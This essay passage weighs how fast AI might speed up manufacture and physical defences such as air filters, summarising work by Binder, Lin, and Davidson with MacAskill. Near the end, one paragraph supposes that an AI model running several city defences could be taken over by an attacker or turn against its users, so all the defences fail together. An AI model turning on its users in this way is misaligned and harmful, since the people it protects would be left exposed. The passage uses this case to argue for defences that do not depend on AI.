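Some researchers expect AI to speed up manufacture by far more than a factor of two. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do and argues that it could then also control robots. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks, whereas mill owners needed about four years to recover the cost of their sprinklers.

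Binder uses American government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Combining these with figures on the equipment each industry holds, Binder finds that if the economy reinvested everything and never ran out of workers, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and has no spare workers to staff extra factories.

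Growth would start slowly because the economy has few autonomous robots and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Binder expects total output to take several years to double at first, and electricity generation about four. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise. A school that wanted new ducts in those years would have to compete with robot factories for builders.

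Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, goes further and considers output that doubles every week. The first phase it describes, in which AI directs human workers, is more modest but may matter sooner. An AI that could talk a beginner through fitting a ventilation unit would ease the shortage of skilled installers before robots could do the job.

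Critics doubt that every task can be automated. Binder answers that even if people had to keep doing one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. New technologies also spread slowly, but Binder considers a few years' delay negligible when nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. On regulation, Binder argues that if one state bans the robots, the factories will move to another.

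These answers apply better to industrial growth than to defences. A few years' delay may not matter to the size of the economy in 2060, but it could use up the whole adaptation buffer. A robot factory can also move to a state that welcomes it, whereas a hospital needs clean air where its patients are. The estimate rests on a calculation, and no economy has come near such growth. Wartime industries multiplied their output for a few years, but they drew workers and materials from the rest of the economy.

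### Why planners expect too much

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) reviews American cases of new military hardware and finds that officials often promised too much too soon. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army said of a missile defence system that "all major engineering problems have been solved". Its successor opened one site in 1975 and closed it within months. The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a gun that fires projectiles with electromagnetic force, and cancelled it in 2021 because the barrel wore out quickly and ships had too little power.

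Lin, a Stanford University researcher, attributes this partly to the planning fallacy, the habit of judging a project by its best case and ignoring how similar projects went. Military culture rewards a can-do attitude, and managers who admit to problems may lose their budgets to a rival programme. Some managers exaggerate deliberately, while others come to believe their own forecasts. Charities and companies that sponsor new defences have the same incentives, since they must also persuade funders.

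Lin cites Amara's Law, the observation that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. In the 1970s, for example, many officials doubted that the armed forces needed satellite navigation. Soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War carried receivers that weighed eight kilograms, and now nearly every American military vehicle and weapon uses satellite navigation. People could make both errors about AI's effect on deployment, which may be small by 2028 and large by 2045.

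Lin chose cases with a history of grand promises, which makes new hardware look more likely to fail than it is. Weapons that push the limits of physics are also harder to develop than air filters, which already work. The cases are a better guide to the sensors that researchers still have to invent for detecting germs in room air.

Lin also distinguishes hardware, which is limited by physics and production, from technologies that reorganise existing hardware, such as the assembly line or the shipping container. Defence entrepreneurs put AI in the second group, because they can change software without building anything. On that view, AI could help soonest with scheduling, such as deciding which schools get filters first and planning installers' routes. But software can perform poorly outside the laboratory. Lin describes an American system for finding missiles in images that was right about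 25 percent of the time under new conditions, yet had 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers.

In the ten-year example, overestimating how much AI speeds up the work would matter less than underestimating installation time. If research became only five times faster instead of ten, and manufacture 1.5 times faster instead of two, the total would be 7.7 years instead of 7.2. If installation took 50 percent longer than planned, as building work often does, it would add two years.

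Lin recommends independent reviews, staged funding that depends on results, and small local trials of equipment that is good enough to use. For defences, that would mean installing lamps and filters in a few hundred buildings now and recording installers' mistakes.

### Who would run the faster industry

Faster industry would serve whoever controlled it, and the same robots could make air filters or artillery shells. Binder calculates that in an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start would have four times the output of its rival. It could also raise taxes and armies without needing its citizens, much as some oil states do, so its rulers might ignore them. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage, and whether they could lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the race to industrialise.

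How much a lead matters depends on how AI growth rates change over time. In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same, but if the growth rate keeps rising, a small lead becomes a large one. The second-strongest AI would then fall too far behind to protect anyone. This is largely what Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about.

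A further weakness of defences that rely on AI to operate is that they can all fail together. Suppose a city has an outbreak sensor, automatic ventilation and a system for sending out masks, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing in an attack. If they fail independently, all three fail in one attack in a thousand. If the same AI model runs all three, and there is a 5 percent chance that an attacker controls it or that it turns against its users, all three fail in at least one attack in twenty.

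Engineers can avoid much of this by using AI to design, make and install equipment that doesn't need AI to work. A filter with an ordinary switch keeps cleaning the air whatever happens to the model that designed it, and a lamp on a timer is safer in this respect than one that needs a network signal. People can also test such devices without trusting the AI. A technician with a particle counter can check a filter in minutes, whereas an AI-designed vaccine would need a trial. The test would show that the filter removes particles, but not that the AI had chosen the most useful defence to develop.
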